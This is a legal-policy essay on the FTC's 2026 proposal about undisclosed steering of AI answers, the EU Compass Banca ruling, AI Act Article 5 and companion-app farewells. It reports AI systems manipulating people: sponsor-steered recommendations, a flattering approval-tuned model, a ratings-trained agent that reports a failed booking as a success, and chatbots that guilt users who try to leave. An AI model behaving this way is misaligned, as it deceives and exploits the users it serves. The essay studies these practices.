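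Salvi and colleagues could calculate the persuasive assistant's influence because they had assigned the sponsors at random. Without any promotion, people would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time, so the assistant raised that share by about 41 percentage points. For a hotel, anyone can find the equivalent baseline by adding $45 to $180. For an assistant, the baseline is the answer the model would have given without the sponsor. Only the company can easily produce that answer, by running the same questions without the instruction to promote the sponsor. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* presents 15 models for testing whether an auditor can detect such steering from the answers alone.

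## The FTC's 2026 proposal to treat undisclosed steering of AI answers as deception

An auditor who sees only an assistant's answers may be unable to tell whether a sponsor influenced them. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a test based on what the company designed the assistant to do. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company is likely to deceive users through output steering, which means making an assistant serve an objective that users did not set and would not expect, without telling them. If a hotel secretly pays for a recommendation, an assistant that praises its garden without mentioning the nightclub next door could be deceptive because of the payment, even if every sentence is accurate.

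### From slogans to a duty to disclose

The FTC begins by saying that AI companies have told the public, explicitly and implicitly, that "their systems aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. According to Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, the FTC's evidence is marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the slogans "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021.

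The agency then argues that people rely on these claims. According to the draft, as summarized in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), people accept more than 90 percent of AI answers without checking them. The FTC infers from the marketing and this reliance that people reasonably expect an assistant to have no secret objective that distorts its answers.

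The proposal concludes that companies are likely to deceive users if they steer answers "toward unexpected objectives", and away from the objectives users set or would expect, without adequately disclosing it. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes this as the agency's central position. The company's motive makes no difference, as is usual in deception cases.

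Undisclosed steering creates a false belief about whose interests the adviser serves, rather than about a price, as a hidden resort fee does. This fits the FTC's older rule on omissions, under which silence is deceptive if it leaves a reasonable expectation uncorrected. Someone who asks a friend for a hotel recommendation would weigh it differently on learning that the friend earns a commission, whatever the friend said about the hotel.

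The FTC also concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. An assistant may try to be polite, brief and lawful as well as correct. The theory therefore depends on which objectives count as unexpected, and the FTC admits in a footnote that the exact line on bias may be hard to draw.

### Honest errors and adequate warnings

The proposal treats hallucinations, the false statements a model produces because of the technology's limits, differently. The FTC does not think they violate Section 5 "in and of themselves", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026). The agency describes companies as promising to aim for the best answer the technology allows, so a failure of the technology does not break that promise.

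Suppose an assistant tells a guest that a hotel has a swimming pool, and it doesn't. If the model confused two hotels with similar names, that is a hallucination. If the booking company had trained the model to increase sales, and the model had learned that mentioning a pool leads to bookings, the false claim would result partly from the company's choice of objective. The guest could not tell which had happened. An investigator might be able to, by comparing the model's errors before and after that training, or by checking whether they mostly make hotels sound better.

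Under the FTC's proposal, a company can avoid liability for steering by disclosing it, but a disclosure in the terms of service is not enough. The disclosure must plainly correct the impression that the system aims for the most accurate answer, and it must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what users expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) reads this as requiring a disclosure that actually changes users' expectations. The FTC gives companies little guidance on how to do that, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026).

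A small label might well fail this standard. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people were often unaware of which books the assistant was promoting, despite the "Sponsored" tags. To be safe, a company would have to ask users what they had understood, much as in the audits Willis proposes. Even then, it could keep much of its influence over users' choices, because the FTC's standard concerns only what they expect.

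### An executive order and a Colorado law

The proposal stems from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models" (FTC, 2026). The commissioners approved the notice 2–0, and Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public for evidence of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

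The FTC's examples match that purpose. They include companies that change answers to advance an ideology, respond to political pressure, or avoid liability under a state law, according to Inside Privacy (2026). In one, a developer secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that all but one of the examples are hypothetical. According to Sayyed, the claim that companies are secretly training models to distort facts traces back to a single Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

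The FTC names one state law, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, and refers to the revised version that the state enacted on 14 May 2026. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the original rules against "algorithmic discrimination" when the FTC's draft appeared. The revised act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). It can make AI companies liable if their customers' use of a system leads to discrimination. The FTC argues that this gives companies a reason to alter answers, and that doing so without telling users would be deceptive even if the company was trying to obey the state.

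The agency concludes from this that federal law preempts (overrides) such a state law where the two conflict. This is the weakest step in the proposal, because the FTC's own position on disclosure seems to remove the conflict. A company could satisfy both laws by adjusting its system as Colorado requires and telling users that it has done so. Sayyed makes this argument, and the International Center for Law & Economics agrees that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. The FTC's best reply is that a sufficiently prominent disclosure would drive customers away and so frustrate the purpose of federal law. But Section 5 has always allowed a company to sell a product that people like less once they know the truth about it.

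Courts are also unlikely to defer to the agency on this point, because they give limited weight to views on preemption that an agency announces without a formal rulemaking procedure. The ACLU (2026) reminded Ferguson of his own view that legislating should be left to legislators.

The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have finalized or revised the statement since. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that even a final version would not be a rule or create new duties. A company whose conduct conflicted only with the statement would not face the civil penalties that StubHub risked, at least for a first offence, and the FTC would have to prove deception in the usual way.

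### A sponsor, a refusal and a flattering model

Undisclosed sponsorship fits the proposal's general wording well, even though the FTC's examples concern ideology. A user who asks for the best hotel has set an objective, and an instruction to favour hotels that pay a commission replaces it with another. The instruction is often written in the system prompt, where investigators can find it. The FTC would not have to show that each caveat about a rival or each flattering adjective was misleading by itself.

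The FTC could already pursue hidden sponsorship under its earlier decisions on paid rankings, so the proposal would mainly add a general account of why hidden sponsorship is deceptive. How far that account reaches depends on the product, because expectations vary with a system's purpose, audience and disclosures, as the trade group ACT argued in its comments. People expect a shoe shop's chatbot to recommend that shop's shoes, but perhaps not to push the most profitable pair when they have asked which is best for bad knees. The draft is about companies that market AI systems, so it is less clear how it applies to a shop that only installs one, although the shop remains subject to Section 5.

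A safety refusal also departs from what the user asked for, but the FTC largely exempts it. According to Sayyed, a footnote excludes refusals to produce content the First Amendment does not protect, along with limits imposed for cybersecurity. He objects that the FTC offers no analysis to justify the exemption. In his view, an undisclosed safety limit steers a user away from her objective just as much as an undisclosed commitment to equity does.

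The two cases do differ, because a user who gets an open refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. That reasoning would also cover an open refusal to produce lawful content, which the footnote as Sayyed describes it does not mention. It would not cover an assistant that silently gives a vaguer or worse answer because the developer considers the topic risky, since the user might take that answer for the best one available. If undisclosed steering is deceptive at all, such an answer seems a better example of it than a refusal, whatever the developer's reasons.

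The hardest case is a model tuned for approval, like the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI chose to reward answers that users rated highly, but it did not intend the model to flatter them. It could say that the flattery was a failure of the technology, much like a hallucination, but its good intentions would not be a defense. The FTC could reply that the company made approval an objective, and that people who asked whether their business plan was sound expected an accurate assessment.

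Both positions have some support in the draft, and none of the FTC's examples resembles this case. The FTC's central sentence is about steering towards unexpected objectives, and it contains no requirement that anyone intended the particular answers. But its concession about multiple objectives helps the company, because many people would expect a developer to use ratings to improve its product.

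The company's knowledge would probably decide such a case in practice. A developer that finds its model flattering users and withdraws it within days has had little chance to deceive anyone knowingly. If its measurements instead show that the flattery keeps people subscribing and it leaves the model in place, it is choosing to keep an objective that conflicts with accuracy, and its silence is much closer to ordinary deception. An assistant trained directly on sales would be an easier case than either, since few users of a travel adviser would guess that the company had rewarded it for each booking.

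### Did the companies promise this?

Sayyed supports much of the proposal. He agrees that AI products fall under Section 5, that a buried disclaimer is inadequate, and that design choices differ from hallucinations. His main objection is that the FTC has assumed the facts that its 1983 policy statement on deception requires it to show.

He doubts that the slogans amount to a promise. "Meet your thinking partner" is what lawyers call puffery, praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers do not take it seriously. Sayyed says the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence for each company to show that people read the slogan as a promise to pursue no other objective. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers say about their products and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement.

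The 90 percent figure also does not establish what people expect. It comes from a Forbes article; according to its headline, Anthropic found that 91 percent of users do not fact-check AI. People may fail to check answers because they trust the company's objectives, because checking is tedious, or because little depends on the answer. Sayyed adds that they may expect a system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

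He raises a similar problem with materiality. The 1983 statement calls for special care with implied claims that the FTC cannot presume matter to buyers. It also says the FTC will look closely before acting in cases involving products that are cheap, bought often and easy to evaluate, because competition already keeps their sellers in check. Many AI services are cheap and used often, although a single answer can be hard to evaluate.

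The FTC's best reply is that the same 1983 statement lets it presume what people believe in some cases of omission, as with the dealer who hides a nearly new car's earlier use. It is similarly safe to presume that people asking for advice do not expect the adviser to be paid for a particular answer. The FTC could also use specific promises some companies have made, such as OpenAI's statement that advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's answers, instead of slogans.

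This reply works much less well for politics. People disagree about which answers to a contested historical question are slanted, so it is hard to say what a reasonable user expects. Sayyed would limit the theory to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. He would exclude how persuasive advice is and what viewpoint it takes. That would make the policy easier to apply, but it could exclude the hotel assistant, whose recommendation is a matter of opinion. It may be better to draw the line at the assistant's objective, because an investigator can verify whether a company told its assistant to favour a sponsor without having to decide which hotel is best.

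### Free speech and the missing neutral answer

Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that no unaltered model exists for a company to return to. Developers have to train a model further before it is useful for many tasks, and every step involves their judgement. A reader can check a single fact in an answer, but the groups think calling a language model accurate as a whole makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate. The law firm ZwillGen makes a similar point in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

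The groups then argue that the First Amendment protects those judgements. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to display and how. The three groups say nobody would accept it as consumer protection if an agency announced that newspapers had promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer.

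The groups also accuse the FTC of taking sides, since its examples treat efforts at "so-called 'equity'" as a distortion. An earlier executive order on federal purchases of AI listed ideas to keep out of those systems, including critical race theory and unconscious bias. The groups point out that a later FTC could use the same reasoning against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

The FTC could reply that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, and that the agency would be acting against what a company leads customers to believe about its product. It could add that it would not order the company to change any answer, because the company could disclose its objective instead. The newspaper comparison is also limited, because although a newspaper may be as partisan as it likes, the FTC already treats an advertisement disguised as a news article as deceptive.

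These replies are convincing for a paid recommendation, which can also be compared with the answer the model gives without the sponsor's instruction. They are much less convincing for a model whose developer has views on history, because the FTC would have to decide which answers those views had distorted. Requiring a disclosure does not solve this problem. Sayyed argues that the government may require purely factual disclosures, such as a description of what a system optimizes, but would have a weak case if it made a company label its own judgements as ideology. He also notes that *Moody* did not decide whether training AI models is protected expression.

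The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the administration's concern about state laws. In its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws nationwide, most of them in the states. They argue that companies cannot build fifty versions of a model and that Congress should set a national framework. But they oppose what they call "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC.

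The FTC could partly answer R Street by examining a company's training records and instructions before the model's answers. If the records contain no undisclosed objective, the FTC would have no steering case and no need to judge the answers. If they do contain one, the FTC would still have to show that the objective affected users' decisions, and for political answers that would again require it to judge speech.

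The three digital rights groups also argue that a vague policy invites "jawboning", in which officials informally pressure companies to change what their products say. The proposal's lack of legal force does not remove this risk, because a company facing a possible investigation may give in before any court has considered whether the FTC's theory is sound. The FTC could reduce the risk by stating neutrally which objectives companies must disclose, as Sayyed recommends.

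Some commenters shared the agency's underlying concern. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from FDD, a national security think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer-protection issue because hidden influences on models mislead consumers.

### When correcting bias improves accuracy

Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the proposal could affect companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income people, objects that the FTC has the relationship between bias and accuracy backwards. In the center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, Odette Williamson says that removing bias makes systems "more accurate, not less". The center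 also joined a comment by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and other groups urging the FTC to withdraw the draft.

A lending example shows when Williamson is right. Suppose 90 of every 100 applicants from one district would repay a loan, but a bank's staff used to approve only 60. A model that learned to copy the staff would reject at least 30 good borrowers. Correcting it would make its predictions more accurate and its decisions fairer.

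The two aims can also conflict. Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants from a second district would repay, and the bank requires the model to approve 90 from each district. The model would then have to approve at least 20 people who would not repay. There may be good reasons for such a requirement, but it would not make the model better at predicting repayment.

The FTC can reply that it is concerned only with companies that "suppress accuracy" in favour of another objective, so the first kind of correction would not be steering. That is a fair reading of its words, but the draft would be safer if it said so explicitly, because a company that isn't sure which kind of correction it has made may make none, to be cautious. Loan applicants also generally don't choose the bank's software. If the software wrongly rejects them, a disclosure to the bank about the model's objectives does little for them.

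### From exaggerated claims to the conduct of agents

Most of the FTC's earlier AI cases were simpler because they concerned claims that someone could check. In September 2024, under Lina Khan, the agency announced Operation AI Comply with five actions, according to Mondaq's *One Year In, FTC's Operation AI Comply Continues Under New Administration*. The campaign targeted companies that exaggerated their use of AI or what the AI could do. DoNotPay, for instance, had advertised a "robot lawyer".

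The FTC continued the campaign's approach after the change of administration. Workado advertised a tool that it said could identify AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy. According to Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising*, the tool's accuracy outside academic writing was about 53 percent, little better than guessing between two options. The FTC finalized its order against the company in August 2025. The case also shows a limit to any exception for honest errors. The tool's wrong answers came from flaws in the technology, but Workado was still responsible for the accuracy rate it advertised.

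Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review, including details the user had not supplied. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) explained a settlement that would stop the company from offering a service for writing reviews. The agency's theory was that Rytr gave others the means to deceive. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, objecting to treating a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud. In December 2025, under Ferguson's chairmanship, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the order burdened innovation and that the complaint had not shown a violation.

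Steering is the company's own conduct, so the 2026 proposal does not repeat the theory that Ferguson rejected in Rytr. But like the Rytr case, it relies on possible harm. The FTC withdrew the Rytr order partly because a complaint should show more than a tool's potential for misuse, yet nearly all the examples in its proposed policy are hypothetical. An actual case of undisclosed steering, with the company's instructions and evidence of what users believed, would do more to establish the proposal's theory than finalizing the policy statement.

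In September 2026 Ferguson said that companies are responsible for what their AI agents do, agents being assistants that carry out tasks such as booking a room. This principle fits existing deception law and would prevent the booking company from blaming its model for choosing the $180 wording.

This position is harder to reconcile with a broad exception for hallucinations. If a travel company's agent reported a failed booking as a success, like the assistant that Williams and colleagues trained, the company might call the message a technical error. But a traveller without a ticket has still received a false statement about a purchase, whatever the model's objective. The two positions are compatible only if the exception is narrow, so that a genuine error disproves a hidden objective but does not excuse a false statement about what the customer has bought.

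## European law: the Compass Banca ruling on framing and the AI Act's ban on manipulation

The FTC's theory of steering works best when a company has hidden an objective from its users. Two European laws could apply even if the company hides nothing and every statement is true. The 2005 consumer directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025.

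### Loans and insurance at Compass Banca

In November 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on interpreting EU law, ruled explicitly on framing in *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024). The case concerned an Italian bank that offered customers personal loans and insurance together between January 2015 and July 2018. Customers could borrow without the insurance, which covered risks not necessarily connected to the loan, but the bank presented both offers at once and left no time between the two signatures.

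Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, thought this arrangement pushed people into buying the insurance. According to Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, the authority argued that customers widely saw the two contracts as one inseparable offer. It also considered the practice more serious because loan applicants usually need money quickly.

In negotiations over a remedy, Compass Banca offered to make it clearer that the insurance was optional and to let every customer cancel it without affecting the loan. The AGCM also wanted seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused, partly because its competitors would not have to wait. It proposed instead to contact customers a week after they signed, ask whether they wanted to keep the policy, and pay the premium for that week.

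Both proposals gave customers a week to think, but under the bank's version they would already have signed. The American flight experiments suggest this matters, since most people who picked the flight with hidden fees kept it even when they could start over. The AGCM rejected the bank's proposal. In November 2019 it found the practice aggressive, prohibited it and fined the bank €4.7 million.

Compass Banca argued that the authority had condemned the sale of two products together without proving that anyone had been pressured. It lost in a regional court and appealed to Italy's Council of State, which asked the CJEU for guidance.

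### An average consumer with biases

The Council of State first asked what kind of person the average consumer is. The directive describes someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, which could mean the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory. Real people have limited attention and memory, and their preferences can change with how a seller presents an offer.

The CJEU kept the directive's definition of the average consumer but interpreted it realistically. "Well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be presumed to know rather than the details of a particular deal. A customer who does not know that a bank's insurance is optional can therefore still be an average consumer. Someone reasonably observant and circumspect can also have cognitive biases, which are predictable errors of judgment. National courts may take a bias into account if it would materially distort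 such a person's behaviour.

This weakens a defence that sellers often use. A hotel that advertises $180 and adds $45 later cannot simply reply that an attentive guest would have added the two. In the 1998 experiment on split prices, more than half of participants seem to have counted only part of the surcharge, so it is hard to attribute the mistake to an unusually careless minority.

However, the CJEU held that an authority must establish that the practice, in its particular circumstances, is likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour; a mere risk of bias is not enough. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this threshold rather high and call the ruling a "cautious update". They expect courts in different countries to disagree about how much proof is needed.

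A laboratory study can show that a bias exists, but not that it affected one bank's customers. A company's own A/B test is much closer to what the CJEU asked for, because it measures the effect of a specific presentation on real customers. Its result may still be hard to interpret. In the booking company's case, the shorter $180 wording brings in 60 bookings per 1,000 users, compared with 50 for the clearer wording. If everyone who books with the clearer wording would also book with the shorter one, the shorter wording changes the decisions of only ten users in 1,000. The typical user does the same thing either way, but those ten are one-sixth of those who book when shown the shorter wording. The directive leaves it to the court to judge whether the average consumer is the average reader of the answer or the average buyer.

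### Why framing is not aggressive in itself

The Council of State also asked whether a practice could be aggressive because its framing made an optional purchase look compulsory. The CJEU first checked the directive's annex of practices that are always unfair. The annex is exhaustive, and offering a loan and unrelated insurance together isn't on it, so authorities must judge that practice case by case.

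The CJEU then considered whether such an offer could be aggressive merely because the bank allowed no time for reflection. Showing two offers side by side is not in itself harassment or coercion in the everyday sense of those words, so the remaining question was undue influence. Undue influence requires a trader in a position of power to apply pressure, and the CJEU describes this as actively forcing the consumer's will in a certain direction. Two simultaneous offers do not in themselves involve pressure, even if they are likely to create a framing bias.

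The same offer could become aggressive if the trader's further conduct put pressure on the customer. The CJEU referred to its 2019 ruling on Orange Polska, a Polish telecoms company whose customers signed contracts while a courier waited. That arrangement was not aggressive by itself, but it could become so if the courier made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking, for example by warning that any delay would bring worse terms.

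The bank's practice could be misleading even without pressure. A trader may not deceive consumers about whether they need a service, and the CJEU noted that customers might have thought they could not get the loan without the insurance. This was more plausible because the insurance covered some risks, such as illness, that can prevent a borrower from repaying. A trader who presents two separate offers together may therefore have to explain that they are not linked. Compass Banca said it had explained this, and the CJEU left the facts to the Italian court.

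The ruling also allows authorities to order a cooling-off period, but only as a remedy. According to a legal database's summary, IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), an authority must first establish that a particular trader's practice is unfair. It can then order the cooling-off period only if no equally effective measure would interfere less with the trader's freedom to do business.

On 8 July 2025 the Council of State applied these answers. The court held that this kind of framing is aggressive only with proof of undue influence or of a capacity to considerably limit consumers' freedom of choice, according to the Italian administrative courts' bulletin, Giustizia amministrativa's *Newsletter n. 28/2025* (2025).

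Suppose a bank's AI assistant tells a customer, "Your loan is approved. Here are the loan agreement and the payment protection policy for you to sign." Both statements are true. After Compass Banca, an authority would have little chance of showing that this message is aggressive, but a good chance of showing that it misleads customers about whether they need the policy. The bank could correct the message by adding that the policy is optional.

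The ruling is less useful against the assistant that praises a hotel's garden and barely mentions the nightclub. The assistant's warm tone puts no pressure on the guest, and if the nightclub appears in the last line, the guest may not hold any false belief. An authority could still use the directive's general clause, which requires neither pressure nor deception. It would have to show that an honest travel adviser would have given the nightclub more prominence, and that this would have changed the average guest's decision.

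### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act borrows some of the directive's language but adds a requirement of harm. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Material distortion.** The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
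- **Impaired informed decision.** It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, give examples of each condition. The guidelines do not bind courts or companies, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

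The Commission interprets the first condition broadly. Its examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to see and "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content so that people do not notice other content. This could describe the assistant that dwells on the garden. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation, and they can qualify even if the person is aware of them but cannot resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

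The Commission takes the view that a system can meet the "purposefully" condition without any human intending it to, although the word seems to require that somebody planned the manipulation. Its example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because people's feedback can be "gamed" with them. This is close to what Williams and colleagues found when they trained a model on simulated users' ratings. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation, provided the developer has taken suitable precautions against significant harm that is reasonably likely. A court might read "purposefully" more strictly, particularly as the Commission argues that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

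For the second condition, the Commission takes inspiration from the consumer directive. As under the directive, an authority only has to show that a distortion is likely, and it normally considers the average member of the affected group. But if manipulation is highly personalised, the Commission would allow an authority to examine its effect on specific individuals. This would help an authority assess a model like the one that gave harmful encouragement only to the few users who rewarded it.

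The third condition may go further than the directive. In the Commission's view, people make an informed decision only if they understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their own behaviour. A shopper who knows the price and quality of every book might still not understand how an assistant may be affecting their choice if it quietly adds caveats about unsponsored books.

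The fourth condition excludes most of the cases considered so far because it requires the harm to be significant, which the directive does not. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. A $45 resort fee would hardly be a significant harm to one guest, and neither would a disappointing novel, but an expensive payday loan might be. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water, which could lead to a heart attack.

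Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and that materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An authority does not have to show that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or that the person's decision was uninformed. This would be the more suitable provision if a lender's assistant singled out people in financial distress and steered them towards loans they could not repay. It would be harder to apply to the distress of Compass Banca's customers, because the bank offered the same package to everyone and an unwanted insurance policy may not be a significant harm.

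### Persuasion, labels and honest errors

The Act does not ban lawful persuasion. The Commission associates persuasion with openness and respect for autonomy. A system may appeal to reason and emotion if it gives accurate information, is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge what it tells them. Personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

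By this standard, the sponsored-books experiment's assistant with labels and a warning looks like ordinary salesmanship, while the covert one concealed an aim that a shopper would need to know about. Yet the labelled version steered more people to sponsored books, so the guidelines' distinction depends on the method of influence rather than its strength. Neither version would cause significant harm, because the books were cheap.

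The Act separately requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are talking to a machine. In July 2026 the European Commission approved draft guidance on this duty, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Such a label corrects a false belief about who is speaking but does not reveal a sponsor. The Commission accepts in the Article 5 guidelines that a labelled system can still deceive people or distort their behaviour.

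Like the FTC, the Commission makes an exception for hallucinations, but it attaches more conditions. A system that incidentally produces false information may not count as deceptive, particularly if its provider has told users about its limits and built in safeguards. The provider must also keep it out of sensitive contexts, such as health and elections, where serious harm is likely. The exception could cover an assistant that invented a swimming pool for a hotel, but probably not one that invented a safe dose of a medicine.

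### Enforcement so far

Each EU country has authorities that enforce the AI Act, and anyone who believes a company has broken it can complain to them. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The consumer directive still applies alongside the Act, so a company could break both with the same chatbot.

No authority appears to have announced a fine under the ban on manipulation. Italian authorities have used older laws against chatbot developers. In 2025 the data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, a companion app, €5 million for violating privacy law. The AGCM, which had fined Compass Banca, investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek under consumer law for failing to warn users clearly enough about hallucinations. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

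The authorities may prefer these laws because violations are easier to prove. The AGCM did not have to show that a wrong answer had seriously harmed anyone. Under Article 5, it would also have had to link a manipulative or deceptive technique to a distorted decision, and that decision to the harm.

In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on changes to the AI Act but did not rewrite its ban on manipulation. The main changes postpone the rules for high-risk systems and ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

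### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Both laws are harder to apply to influence that contains no false statement and sells nothing on the spot. Companion apps, for example, offer a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested how such apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a GPT model play a person chatting with a companion on six apps, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. After the companion's fourth reply, they sent an ordinary farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response. They did this 200 times on each app and checked all 1,200 responses by hand for emotional manipulation.

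Roughly four in ten responses contained it. The researchers sorted these responses into six types:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss
- implying that leaving would hurt the companion
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing the companion as physically holding the user back, for instance by grabbing an arm

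One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none of these replies, so companies can build a companion that doesn't produce them when users leave.

The 1,200 conversations used simulated users, so they show what the apps do but not whether it manipulates people. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion and then received either a neutral or a manipulative farewell. The most effective farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The absolute increase may be small, because most people leave after a neutral farewell. For example, if ten people send one further message between them after a neutral farewell, a 14-fold increase means 14 messages, an average of 1.4 each.

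The reasons people stayed are more informative for the law. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or because the reply annoyed them and they wanted to respond, not because they were enjoying themselves. The manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. But the participants had no long relationship with the companion. Someone who has talked to it every night for a year might feel more guilt and less annoyance, and could find it harder to leave.

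### Aggressive, banned or neither

Three typical replies by an AI companion to a user's goodbye show how the laws differ. In the first, the companion asks, "You're leaving me already?" In the second, it offers to show the user one more picture, which the app can actually produce. In the third, it ignores the goodbye and asks another question. None of these replies contains a plainly false statement. A companion that claimed to be lonely would raise the separate issue of misrepresenting what it is.

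An authority that wanted to use the consumer directive would first have to identify a transactional decision. The CJEU has interpreted the term widely, and it held in an Italian supermarket case that even deciding to enter a shop can count. In guidance from 2021, the Commission took the view that continuing to use an online service, such as by scrolling through a feed, is also a transactional decision. If that is right, so is continuing to chat with an AI assistant, even on a free app where the user buys nothing. The case would be easier to make if the extra messages used up paid credits or the user was trying to cancel a subscription.

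The authority would then need to show pressure. Unlike Compass Banca's two contracts, the first reply comes when a person tries to leave, and it works by making them feel responsible for someone's feelings. An app that has encouraged a lonely user to treat it as a partner arguably has a position of power over that user, and it uses that position to delay their departure. This is plausibly undue influence, especially if the companion repeats the appeal after a second goodbye. Under the directive, courts must consider the timing and persistence of a practice, and whether a trader knowingly exploits a serious misfortune that affects someone's judgment. A recent bereavement could qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not be serious enough.

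The offer of another picture puts hardly any pressure on the user, much like a cliffhanger at the end of a television drama. Yet farewells that hinted at something worth staying for were among the most effective in the experiments, so the reply the law would treat most leniently may also be among those that keep people longest.

Some entries in the annex of practices that are always unfair resemble a companion app's refusal to accept a user's goodbye. A trader may not stay in a consumer's home after being asked to leave, or give the impression that a consumer can't leave the premises before signing a contract. But these entries concern home visits and contracts, and because the CJEU treats the annex as exhaustive, an authority can't extend them to companion apps by analogy.

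Article 5 of the AI Act does not require a transactional decision. A guilt appeal fits the Commission's description of a purposefully manipulative technique, since it exploits an emotional vulnerability and may be hard to resist even after the user recognises it. It is less clear that it impairs the user's ability to make an *informed* decision, because people who stay out of curiosity or annoyance know what they are doing and can close the app.

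The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. One or two extra messages harm nobody. However, the Commission points out that psychological harm can build up over time without being immediately apparent, and it gives a companion app with human-like features as an example. An authority could argue that hundreds of such farewells helped make a user so dependent on the app that they lost sleep or withdrew from friends. It would need evidence that separates the farewells' contribution from everything else that made the companion attractive. If the users were children, the authority could rely on Article 5(1)(b) without classifying the technique, but it would still have to prove significant harm.

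The table gives the most likely result for an adult user, and adds a recent law from Washington State that protects minors.

| Reply to a goodbye | EU consumer directive | AI Act, Article 5 | Washington law, if the user is a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt about leaving | Possibly aggressive, especially if repeated | Only with significant harm | Covered by name |
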